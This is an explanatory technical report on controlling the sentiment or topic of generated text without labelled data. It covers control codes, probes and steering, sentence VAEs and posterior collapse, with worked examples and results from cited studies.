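# Controlling the sentiment or topic of generated text without labelled training data

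## What does it mean to control the sentiment or topic of a text without labels?

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a favourable review or a paragraph about football. Such properties are hard to control because they belong to the text as a whole, while most language models write one word at a time and no single step determines what the whole will be like. One remedy is to train the model on texts that people have labelled by sentiment or topic, but most text has no such labels. Bosc and Vincent (2020) note in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?* that language models are powerful and relatively easy to train, but developers usually train them without labels, and the finished model offers no easy way to set sentiment or topic.

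### How a language model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and gives each possible next word a probability. In one example, with a vocabulary cut down to four words, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. It actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English tokens and words mostly coincide.

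The procedure rests on the chain rule of probability. For a text x of n tokens,

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The chain rule is exact for any distribution over texts, so generating text from left to right doesn't exclude any distribution in principle. But each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it, so there is no separate factor for sentiment.

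At each position the network computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers (a thousand or more in all but small models) that encodes information about the text so far. In the usual last step, described in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), a matrix turns the final hidden state into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 produce the four probabilities above. A control method can act at any point in this process, by adding an input, altering hidden states or shifting logits.

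This report uses two measures of uncertainty, entropy and perplexity. Entropy is the average surprise in a distribution, −Σ p ln p. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The four-word distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats, while a distribution with only one possible outcome has an entropy of zero. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a real text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token in the text. An average of 1.21 nats gives a perplexity of 3.4, equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers report perplexity alongside control because a method can easily force the sentiment of a text by ruining its English.

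### A hidden coin

In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) argues that a standard model of this kind decides nothing except which tokens to produce. A model trained on clearly favourable and clearly hostile film reviews will write both well, but it never decides that a review will be favourable. It produces some words, and the later words follow whatever sentiment the earlier ones happened to suggest.

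His toy version replaces the review with a string of 0s and 1s. A fair coin Z lands on 0 or 1 and stays hidden. Each symbol copies Z, except that it flips with some small probability, here 0.1, independently of the others. For anyone who can see Z, prediction is trivial: if Z is 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came before. (Fleuret's printed formulas swap the flip probability with its complement. The figures here follow his description in words.)

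A model that cannot see Z has to work backwards from the string. Each 1 multiplies the odds that Z is 1 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each 0 divides them by 9. If the string so far has d more 1s than 0s, then

P(Z = 1) = 9ᵈ / (1 + 9ᵈ), and P(next symbol = 1) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(Z = 1).

| Symbols so far | P(Z = 1) | P(next symbol = 1) | Entropy of the next symbol, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
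| 1 | 0.900 | 0.82 | 0.471 |
| 1, 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.346 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.327 |
| 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The model generates strings with exactly the right statistics, but it has no input for setting Z. The first symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it largely determines the rest of the string, because the model infers the attribute from its own output. Forcing the first symbol to be 1 helps, but one in ten strings that begin with 1 still belongs to Z = 0 and will consist mostly of 0s. Fleuret points to another weakness, which the last row of the table shows. One stray symbol returns the model to its initial uncertainty about Z, and in real text, inferring the attribute is much harder than counting symbols.

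The example also shows how little knowing a global attribute reduces the training loss. Knowing Z can lower the loss by at most 0.693 nats over the entire string, however long, because that is all the information in a fair coin flip. About 0.51 of those nats come from the first two symbols, after which a model without Z can mostly infer it. If a model's loss on a hundred-word review is 3 nats per word, its total loss is 300 nats, and knowing in advance whether the review was favourable would reduce that by less than one. A method that relies on better prediction alone to find sentiment therefore has only a small signal to learn from.

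### What a label provides

A label hands the model Z at the start. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did this on a large scale for the time, with a model of 1.63 billion parameters. They placed control codes, short strings that name the kind of text, in the training data ahead of the text itself, so that the model learned

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c).

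The code c appears in every factor, including the one for the first word.

The codes came from information that already accompanied the 140 GB of training text, so nobody annotated the text to create them. This information was the name of a Reddit forum, a web address, or the star rating on an Amazon review. Given the code for reviews and "Rating: 5.0", the model praised a hair product, while "Rating: 1.0" led it to complain about a flimsy case. When the opening words were "A knife", the model wrote about a stabbing under the code for horror and about a tool that "does the job well" under the code for reviews.

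Keskar and colleagues present this as keeping the advantages of unsupervised learning. That is more or less fair for topic but not for sentiment, because a star rating is a label that the customer supplied, and the model saw it throughout training. The sources also determine which codes are available. When *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared its method with CTRL on seven topics, five had a match among CTRL's roughly 50 codes, but Military and Space did not. A code also brings along everything else that is typical of its source. The knife review, for example, breaks off for a line reading "Rating: 4.0" because reviews looked that way in the training data.

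Most text comes without a sentiment rating. Developers train large models mainly on pages scraped from the web, and Jurafsky and Martin report that one widely used collection contains 156 billion tokens and another contains three trillion. Training at that scale works because nobody has to annotate the text. The model learns to predict the next word, and the text already contains the correct answer. Nearly every page also has a web address, which often hints at the topic, but nothing comparable shows whether a forum comment is warm or bitter.

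### Global attributes and superficial features

A substitute for the label would have to capture a global attribute, a property that no single word determines. For example, "I expected to hate this film, and for the first hour I did" doesn't show whether the review is favourable. Superficial features, such as the first words, the length or a handful of typical words, are usually what gets mistaken for a global attribute. They coincide with sentiment and topic often enough to make a measurement misleading. If reviews that open with "Love" are mostly favourable, a method that controls only the opening word will appear to control sentiment.

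A code that records only a text's opening words or length may correlate with its sentiment or topic, but Bosc and Vincent argue that it gives users no control they don't already have. Anyone can type the opening words and let the model continue, or stop the sampling at a chosen length. This problem arises in practice, as they found that variational autoencoders (models that learn their own code for each text) tend to store just these two things. In the coin example, a code that recorded only the first symbol would agree with the hidden attribute Z nine times in ten. It would look like an excellent measure of Z but would add nothing to what users can do by forcing the first symbol.

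Vocabulary is a less clear case. A text full of "goalkeeper" and "penalty" is very probably about football, so controlling word choice comes close to controlling topic. Word choice is a weaker guide to sentiment, because a writer can negate words of praise or blame, use them ironically, or change their mind halfway through.

### Where labels can enter

"Without labels" is ambiguous, because labels can enter at three places. CTRL uses them in training the model.

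Labels can also be used to find out which internal setting means "positive". A model trained on unlabelled reviews may contain a switch that separates praise from complaint, but its training doesn't determine which position is which, and the model would predict equally well with the two swapped. Someone has to read samples or use labelled examples to tell them apart. Bosc and Vincent train their models on unlabelled text, then fit classifiers to the codes using anything from 5 labelled texts per class to the whole labelled training set. One person can label five texts per class in a few minutes, but a method that needs the full labelled set saves its user very little work.

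The last place labels can enter is the evaluation of the output. Researchers commonly run a classifier over the generated texts and count how many have the requested attribute. The generating model still uses no labels, but the score is subject to the classifier's errors, and a classifier that relies on typical words will score texts higher for containing them.

The term "unsupervised" does not specify which of these a method avoids. In style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another tone, it usually means that the researchers had no pairs of texts with the same content in both tones. A recent example is *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which for sentiment uses Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, sorted by star rating into five sets of 130,000. A commercial model rewrites reviews to a requested rating, a classifier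 trained on the rated reviews filters out rewrites that miss it, and the rest are used to form training pairs. A further round of training combines a reward from the same kind of classifier with a reward for using words typical of the requested rating. The method therefore starts without pairs but uses labels at nearly every stage.

If a method claims to work from unlabelled text, it seems reasonable to bar labels from training but allow them for naming a setting and checking the output, as long as the number of labels is small or at least known.

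### Four tests

A setting produced by some method, such as a code, a direction inside the network or an instruction, controls sentiment only if four conditions hold. The setting must carry information about the text. That information must concern the whole text, not just its opening, its length or a few words. The setting must keep its meaning across texts, so that the value that produces praise for a restaurant also produces praise for a telephone. And the output must change when the setting changes.

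Researchers usually detect information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read an attribute from a model's hidden states or codes. If the probe beats chance on new texts, the information is there. But *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. This is the same superficial problem as before. The standard precaution is a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to words and check whether the probe learns those just as well.

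*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, includes a requirement similar to that of constant meaning: findings should hold under a new random seed or a paraphrase of the input. Causal validity is a separate requirement in the review. It includes specificity, so a sentiment setting should not change other behaviour.

A probe that detects a concept well inside a model may not be as good at controlling the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary probes with probes restricted to directions that strongly affect later computation. The restricted probes were slightly worse at detecting concepts, with a median accuracy of 90.4% against 93.8%, but 17% to 118% better at steering the output, depending on the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke down a probe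 for truthfulness and removed the internal features it relied on. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for equally large sets that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random sets.

A setting can keep its meaning on new texts and still fail to control the model's output. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) searched Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for a direction that separates settled gains and losses from ones still open, a distinction that affects how people gamble. They found one that also worked on prompts not used to find it. But adding it to the model's hidden states, or subtracting it, while the model chose a wager left the median wager unchanged at every strength they tried.

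*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) gives the most direct warning that a model's internal code can indicate the requested sentiment when the generated text doesn't have it. Its models, trained with labels throughout, write reviews from a code that covers four attributes, including sentiment, and a built-in classifier predicts each attribute from the code. Bing and Shao adjusted the code until the classifier predicted the requested attributes. The classifier's predictions then matched the request perfectly, but on four models the generated text had the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, where chance is about 42.5%. The adjusted codes were three to seven times farther from the training codes than codes that worked, and the generator had never learned to handle such inputs. When Bing and Shao instead predicted the typical code for the requested labels, the same models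 reached 55% to 76%, even on a combination of attributes absent from training.

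## How is a latent code learned from unlabelled text, and why does the model tend to ignore it?

A model can have an input for global attributes without labels if it learns the input's values itself. In the coin example, a second network would learn to estimate Z from the whole string and pass the estimate to the model that generates the string. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues built such a model for sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). They hoped that the learned input, called a latent code and written z, would represent properties such as style and topic, while the word-by-word part of the model handled the rest.

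### The sentence autoencoder

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns a text into a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the text from the code. Like next-word prediction, training an autoencoder needs no labels. Bowman and colleagues used LSTMs for both networks. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state after each.

A plain autoencoder is a poor generator. Training puts each sentence's code wherever reconstruction is easiest, so points between the codes may not decode to sensible sentences. When Bowman and colleagues decoded points on the line between the codes of a sentence about buying groceries and a sentence about horses, one result was "horses are to buy any animal". A plain autoencoder also provides no distribution for sampling new codes.

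They therefore used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design that had already worked for images. It processes a training sentence x in four steps, which Bosc and Vincent write out in full:

1. The encoder reads the sentence, and its last hidden state r serves as a summary.
2. Two linear functions turn r into a vector of means μ and a vector of variances σ². Together these define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x), so each sentence gets a region of the code space instead of a point.
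3. The program draws a code from that region, z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. With the randomness confined to ε, gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ.
4. The decoder receives z together with the true preceding words and gives each next word a probability, p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z).

To write new text, the program skips the encoder and draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior. The prior is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every component.

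### The objective

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training texts:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z)).

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original text, averaged over codes drawn from q(z|x). With its sign reversed it is the reconstruction loss. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this text lies from the prior. For Gaussians, each component of the code contributes

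½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which is the prior itself. A component with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a KL of 0.82 nats. The average KL over all texts is called the rate. Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019) explain in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* that the code cannot carry more information about the text than the rate.

With the reconstruction term alone, training would shrink the variances almost to zero, and the model would become a plain autoencoder again. The KL term penalises such small variances. It also keeps the codes of the training texts in the region from which the program will later draw new ones, so the decoder learns to write plausible sentences from any likely z.

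The objective is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the text under the whole model. The gap between them is exactly KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule. The encoder's distribution q(z|x) only approximates this posterior, and any error in the approximation adds to the loss.

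### What the code was worth on the Penn Treebank

Bowman and colleagues compared their VAE with the same kind of LSTM without a code on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The plain model had a test loss of 100 nats per sentence. The VAE had a loss of 101, made up of 99 for reconstruction and 2 for the KL, so the code lowered the reconstruction loss by one nat but added two nats of KL. The comparison is slightly unfair to the VAE because its figure comes from the lower bound and may overstate its true loss. However, they had restricted their search to models with a KL clearly above zero, and almost all ordinary training runs ended with a KL of zero.

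They then hid the preceding words from the decoder, leaving it only z and the number of words written so far. The plain model's loss rose to 135 nats and the VAE's to 125, of which the KL term now made up 15. The other 110 nats were reconstruction loss, 25 below the plain model's loss, so the code reduced the loss by more than the 15 nats it added. The VAE's perplexity was 380, compared with more than 600 for the plain model under the same restriction. But it predicted text far worse than an ordinary language model, with a loss 25 nats higher.

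### Posterior collapse

When the KL falls to zero, the encoder outputs the prior for every text, z is noise, and the decoder works as an ordinary language model. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Pelsmaeker and Aziz demonstrate it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Their collapsed model produced the same sentence, about a company's expected net income, from every code they drew. When they instead sampled each word from the model's predicted probabilities, the sentences were varied and mostly good, so the decoder had learned English without learning to use z.

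The problem persists. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (late 2025) describes it as a well-known difficulty for text models trained without a special countermeasure, and *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes another remedy.

A collapsed code can look informative when a classifier is given its means μ instead of samples z. Bosc and Vincent trained a VAE on Yelp reviews, and its rate was close to zero. A classifier given the means recovered the sentiment with an F1 score of 81.5% (F1 combines precision and recall), while one given the samples scored 50%, no better than guessing. To see how this can happen, suppose that one component has σ = 1 and a mean of 0.05 for favourable reviews and −0.05 for hostile ones. The means separate the two perfectly, but the KL is only 0.00125 nats, and a sampled z has the correct sign just 52% of the time. The decoder receives only the sample,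 so Bosc and Vincent argue that evaluations should use z, although most published ones used μ.

### How little a label can save

The limit on how much a code can reduce the reconstruction loss explains much of the collapse. As in the coin example, if a decoder already models the text perfectly, giving it the label reduces this loss by at most H nats, where H is the label's entropy. But a code that contains only the label adds at least H nats of rate, so the total loss is unchanged at best.

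Bosc and Vincent list the entropy of the labels in four collections of short texts and the loss of a plain LSTM on each. The last column gives the entropy divided by the loss.

| Collection | Label | Entropy of the label, in nats | Loss per text, in nats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | topic, 4 classes | 1.39 | 128.8 | 1.1% |
| Amazon | sentiment, 5 classes | 1.61 | 82.9 | 1.9% |
| Yahoo | topic, 10 classes | 2.30 | 81.9 | 2.8% |
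| Yelp | sentiment, 2 classes | 0.67 | 34.6 | 1.9% |

On Yelp, knowing the sentiment can lower the model's loss by at most 0.67 nats out of 34.6. Training the same LSTM three times gave losses with a standard deviation of 0.28 nats, so the maximum reduction is little more than twice the variation between runs.

A weak decoder that cannot see the preceding words cannot infer the topic from them, so knowing the topic helps it at every position. The improvement in prediction can then outweigh the penalty for using the code, as it did in the second Penn Treebank test. Large pretrained Transformers predict text much better than an LSTM does, so the code should improve their predictions even less.

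*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) points out that models with the same ELBO can have codes that carry very different amounts of information, so a good value of the objective doesn't guarantee a useful code.

### The bits-back argument

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argue in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that a model that uses its code does worse in practice than one that doesn't, although by the reasoning above the two should do equally well. They treat the VAE as a scheme for sending texts to a receiver who has the same model. The sender first transmits z, in a message of length −log p(z), and then the text, in a message of length −log p(x|z).

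Part of this cost is recoverable. The sender has to choose z at random from q(z|x), and can do so with the bits of some other message in place of random ones. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains, the receiver recovers −log q(z|x) worth of that message free of charge. Having decoded the text, the receiver can compute q(z|x) and work out which bits led to that choice of z. This refund gives bits-back coding its name. The average net cost is exactly the negative of the ELBO, which equals

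−log p(x) + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)).

The second term is waste, caused by an encoder that doesn't match the true posterior. The coin string "1, 1", whose true posterior gives Z = 1 a probability of 0.988, shows how large this term can be. All terms below are measured in nats.

| Model | Rate | Reconstruction loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder without a code | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Decoder with a code, exact encoder | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
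| Decoder with a code, encoder gives Z = 1 a probability of 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Decoder with a code, untrained encoder gives 0.5 | 0 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

With an exact encoder, the sender uses 0.96 nats and recovers 0.07, for a total of 0.89, the same as without a code. Any error in the encoder raises the total. A decoder that ignores z avoids this risk because the true posterior is then the prior, which the encoder can match by giving the same output for every text. Chen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently powerful decoder should ignore the code even if training finds the best possible solution. The decoder will model whatever it can from neighbouring words, and only the remainder will go into z. They applied this to images by limiting the decoder to a small window of nearby pixels, so that large-scale structure had to pass through the code.

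Bowman and colleagues instead treated collapse mainly as an accident of training. Early on, z is mostly noise, while the preceding words easily improve the decoder's predictions. The decoder learns to rely on those words, and then almost no training signal reaches the encoder. More recent theory lends some support to Chen and colleagues. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for collapse that depends on the data and the model's settings, and concludes that collapse is more than a failure of optimisation. However, its criterion compares the variance of the decoder's output with the variance of the data, so it doesn't directly apply to a decoder that outputs words.

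### Changing the loss or the decoder

KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the encoder can store information without penalty, and the full penalty applies only after the decoder has had time to learn to use that information. Bowman and colleagues saw the KL rise sharply early in training, drop sharply as the weight increased, and then recover slowly. The final objective is the ordinary ELBO, so annealing does not prevent a later collapse. Pelsmaeker and Aziz obtained a rate of 3.3 nats on the Penn Treebank after a long search for a good schedule, but other researchers using simpler schedules ended with a rate of zero on the same corpus.

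Word dropout, also from Bowman and colleagues, weakens the decoder. During training it randomly replaces some of the preceding words with a marker for an unknown word, which makes z more useful to the decoder. In their later experiments, on 80 million sentences from e-books, they replaced 75% of the words. However, Pelsmaeker and Aziz found a negligible rate when they used word dropout. Where it does raise the rate, the model may predict text less well.

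Free bits makes a set amount of information free for the whole of training. In the version that Bosc and Vincent use, the loss becomes

max(λ, KL(q(z|x) || p(z))) − E[log p(x|z)],

where λ is the target rate in nats. As long as the KL is below λ, reducing it further brings no benefit, so the model can only gain by using the allowance to reconstruct the text better. The original version, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), applies a separate minimum to each group of components. Written for a code of K components with a total allowance of λ, the KL term becomes

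Σⱼ max(λ/K, KL(q(zⱼ|x) || p(zⱼ))).

This spreads the information across all the components, whereas the version with a single maximum lets one component use the entire allowance. In tests by Pelsmaeker and Aziz, free bits with a target of 5 nats reached a rate of 5.0 and a perplexity of 101.9, compared with 107.1 for a plain language model. To check that the decoder used the code, they measured how accurately it predicted the next word, and found that accuracy was 5.8 points higher with a code drawn for that text than with a random one. With word dropout, the difference was zero.

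A minimum rate alone doesn't guarantee that the code carries information about the text. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) enforces a minimum by choosing families of distributions for the encoder and the prior that can never coincide. Its simplest example is a pair of Gaussians with fixed, different variances. If the encoder's σ is fixed at 0.5 and the prior's at 1, each component has a KL of at least 0.32 nats. But the encoder could still output the same distribution for every text, and z would then carry no information about the text.

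### Training the encoder harder

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, studied when collapse begins. They trained a VAE with a one-number code on artificial sequences and, for 500 of them, tracked the mean of the true posterior and the mean that the encoder output. Early in training, the true posteriors spread out, so the decoder had begun to use z, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. This matches the last row of the coin table, where using the code is much worse than ignoring it. The true posteriors then moved back towards the prior, and the model collapsed.

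Their remedy leaves the objective unchanged. Before each decoder update, they update the encoder until it stops improving, which usually takes 30 to 100 steps. They return to ordinary training once the estimated information in the code stops growing, usually within five passes through the data. Without annealing, this gave rates of 5.6 nats on Yahoo and 3.4 on Yelp, compared with zero for ordinary VAEs. Training took about twice as long on Yahoo and nearly four times as long on Yelp.

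Long, Cao and Cheung (2019), in *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*, argue that the model ignores the code partly because of how the encoder summarises the text. The last hidden state of an LSTM depends mostly on the last few words, so different texts get similar summaries and overlapping codes, from which the decoder learns little. They instead used max pooling, which takes the maximum of each component over all the hidden states. To test the explanation separately, they went back to the last hidden state but added a penalty for similar summaries, which also kept the KL above zero.

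They compared the remedies on Yahoo and Yelp texts averaging 79 and 96 words, longer than the texts in the table of label entropies. Every VAE below also used annealing. The losses are estimates in nats per text.

| Model | Yahoo: loss | Yahoo: rate | Yelp: loss | Yelp: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a code | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| VAE | 328.6 | 0.0 | 358.1 | 0.3 |
| VAE with word dropout | 330.7 | 5.4 | 362.2 | 1.0 |
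| VAE with more encoder training | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 |
| VAE with max pooling | 327.2 | 3.7 | 356.0 | 3.1 |

Max pooling comes close to the results of extra encoder training with about a third as many parameter updates. The table is also relevant to the dispute about what causes collapse. Two of the models use their codes and predict text better than the LSTM without one, so collapse is not the best available solution for decoders of this strength. But the largest gain on Yahoo is only 1.3 nats out of 328, or 0.4%, so the training signal for using the code is weak.

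### Autoencoder pretraining and the decoder reset

An uninformative encoder at the start of training can't be the whole explanation for collapse, because a VAE can collapse even when it starts with an informative one. In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) first trained a plain autoencoder, with no KL term, and used its encoder to initialise a VAE. On the Penn Treebank, the VAE collapsed as soon as training with the full objective began. With annealing added, the rate was only 1.0 nat.

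Their full method keeps the pretrained encoder, replaces the decoder's weights with random ones, and trains both networks with a free-bits loss whose KL weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. With a target of 4, the rate was 5.0 nats and the perplexity was 96.2, compared with 100.5 for a plain LSTM and 101.4 for a collapsed VAE. But the collapsed VAE had the better ELBO, with a loss of 101.3 nats against 101.9, so the quantity that training optimises ranked the two models in the wrong order. This supports part of Chen and colleagues' argument.

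Li, He and colleagues also tested whether the codes separated positive from negative Yelp reviews. A classifier trained on 100 labelled codes was 83.8% accurate, compared with 58.9% with codes from an ordinary VAE and 78.4% with codes from a plain autoencoder. Bosc and Vincent object that the number 100 is misleading, because the experiment used another 10,000 labelled reviews to choose its settings.

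Bosc and Vincent also ran the method with and without the decoder reset, because they saw no clear reason why it should help. They used the single-maximum form of free bits, dropped the annealing, and trained classifiers on the codes with all available Yelp labels.

| Target rate | Decoder reset | Rate reached, in nats | F1 for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 2.36 | 65.2 |
| 2 | yes | 2.27 | 78.6 |
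| 8 | no | 8.23 | 77.4 |
| 8 | yes | 8.12 | 83.5 |

At a target of 2 nats, the reset raised the score from 65.2 to 78.6 even though the rate was slightly lower. Two nats are about three times what the sentiment label requires, so both codes had room for it. Without the reset, much of the information in the code must have been about something other than sentiment.

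## What does a latent code store once the model uses it?

The training objective doesn't favour the global properties that Bowman and colleagues hoped the code would represent. It rewards information of any kind. If the decoder models text perfectly, its average reconstruction loss is

H(x|z) = H(x) − I(x; z),

where H(x) is the entropy of the texts and I(x; z), the mutual information, is the number of nats that the code carries about the text. Only the amount matters. A nat about the first word lowers the loss exactly as much as a nat about the topic.

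Free bits lets the code carry a set number of nats without penalty, but it doesn't control what those nats encode. Bosc and Vincent point out that an encoder could copy the words into the code, in order, until it reached that limit. The ten Yahoo topics have an entropy of 2.30 nats, so a code that carries 8 nats must hold at least 5.7 nats about something other than the topic.

### Which words depend on the code

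*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) provided the first evidence of what the latent code stores. Its VAE takes the encoder's μ and σ as a first guess, then improves them for each text with a few steps of gradient ascent on the ELBO. On Yahoo questions and answers, the best version reached a rate of 7.2 nats and predicted text slightly better than a plain LSTM, so its decoder was clearly using the code.

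To find out where, they computed a saliency for every token:

E[ ‖ ∂ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z) / ∂z ‖ ].

This measure is the length of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the code z, averaged over five codes drawn for the text. A high value means that a small change in z would strongly affect that token's probability.

Saliency was high for the first word, which in this collection often gives the type of question ("what", "how", "why"). It was much higher for early tokens than for late ones, and rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives had higher saliency than words like "the" and "of". A closing parenthesis had a lower saliency (0.24) than an opening one (0.32), presumably because the decoder can predict the closing one from the opening one. The end-of-text marker also had a high saliency, and Kim and colleagues concluded from this that the code contains the text's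 length.

They were optimistic about these results and suggested that changing such a code might one day control the output. The high saliency values for content words somewhat support this. But saliency measures how sensitive a prediction is to the code, not whether the code improves the prediction.

### The loss at each position

Bosc and Vincent measured the improvement directly, in nats. They trained VAEs with target rates of 2 and 8 nats using two of the stronger training methods, autoencoder pretraining with a decoder reset and max pooling. They also trained a plain LSTM of the same size as the decoders. A collapsed VAE behaves exactly like this LSTM, so the losses are comparable. They then averaged the loss at each position over Yahoo texts of exactly 15 words, so that the endings lined up as well as the beginnings.

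If r₀(i) is the plain LSTM's loss at position i and r(i) is the VAE's, the relative improvement is

max(r₀(i) − r(i), 0) / r₀(i).

The improvements were concentrated on the first couple of words and the next-to-last token, where the loss was around 50% lower at a target rate of 8 nats. The other three datasets (AGNews, Amazon and Yelp) showed similar peaks in improvement at both ends. The peak near the end reflects length. On Yelp, for instance, the next-to-last token is a punctuation mark, and the end marker always follows it, so predicting its position means predicting the length of the review.

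The formula gives a fall in loss from 4 nats to 2 the same score as a fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so it exaggerates gains on words that were already easy to predict. It also scores any increase in loss as zero, so only the raw losses show that, on Yelp, the VAEs with a target of 2 nats predicted the words between positions 6 and 13 worse than the plain LSTM did.

When the code lowers the loss on a word, Bosc and Vincent argue that most of the gain should come from information about that word. The lower loss doesn't prove this, because the words of a text depend on each other. But during training the decoder receives the true preceding words, so any information in the code about those words is redundant. A gain at position i must therefore come from information about word i or later words. Words that are far apart are only weakly correlated, so information about a later word helps mainly in predicting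 that later word.

The argument is weaker for global attributes, which concern all the later words at once. In the coin example, a code containing only the hidden coin Z would lower the loss by 53% at the first symbol, 31% at the second and 20% at the third. The reduction shrinks because a decoder without the code soon infers Z from the string. A code for topic could also make the reduction peak at the beginning of a text. It would less easily produce a peak at the end, but testing this requires comparing the VAE with a code known to contain only the label.

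### How often the decoder recovers the first word

Bosc and Vincent made this comparison too. They encoded test texts with the pretrained VAE at 8 nats, decoded the results, and counted how often the first word and the exact number of words matched the original. To represent a code containing only the label, they used a rule that outputs the most frequent first word and the most common length among texts with the same label.

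| Collection | First word, VAE | First word, label only | Length, VAE | Length, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 29.6% | 12.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Amazon | 42.4% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Yahoo | 56.6% | 11.3% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 53.0% | 14.1% | 33.7% | 9.7% |

The VAE recovered the first word two to five times as often as the label-only rule did. Topic or sentiment can't explain the difference, so the peak at the beginning does reflect memorised words.

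The evidence on length is less consistent. On AGNews, the VAE matched the length less often than the label-only rule did. Bosc and Vincent found that the effect was stronger in collections of short texts such as Yahoo and Yelp, and AGNews has the highest loss per text of the four collections. Exact matching is also strict, since a reconstruction one word too long counts as a failure. The zero for Amazon is hard to interpret, because the most common length should match at least a few texts.

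Memorisation can preserve the opening of a text but lose its topic or sentiment. The same VAE reconstructed "What countries have nuclear weapons?" as "What are the pros and cons of smoking?" From a review that began "This movie is horrible", it produced "This movie is great". Bosc and Vincent chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the failure is.

### When three words are enough

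A memorised opening can still predict the label if the first few words reveal it. Bosc and Vincent therefore trained two simple word-based classifiers on each collection, one using the whole text and the other only its first three words.

| Collection | F1, whole text | F1, first three words | Share of the whole-text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 89.0 | 71.9 | 80.8% |
| Yelp | 96.5 | 82.4 | 85.4% |
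| Amazon | 48.9 | 29.7 | 60.7% |
| Yahoo | 63.0 | 19.1 | 30.3% |

News items tend to open with the name of a country, a company or an athlete, which indicates whether the subject is politics, technology or sport. Yahoo questions tend to open with "what is the", so their first words give almost no clue to the topic. Guessing among Amazon's five equally common ratings would already score about 20%, so the share for Amazon is less impressive than it looks.

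This changes how to read some of the scores for latent codes. With the decoder reset and a target of 8 nats, the code predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews with an F1 of 83.5, but predicting it from just three words of the review gives 82.4. That VAE also reproduced the first word of more than half the reviews. A researcher who tested only on Yelp and AGNews could easily conclude that a code stores sentiment or topic when it mostly stores the opening words.

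On the harder collections, the same method scored 28.1 on Amazon, slightly below the three-word classifier, and 37.2 on Yahoo, well above it. The Yahoo result means that the code stores more than the opening. As Bosc and Vincent say, memorisation is partial, and the code also stores some information about the topic.

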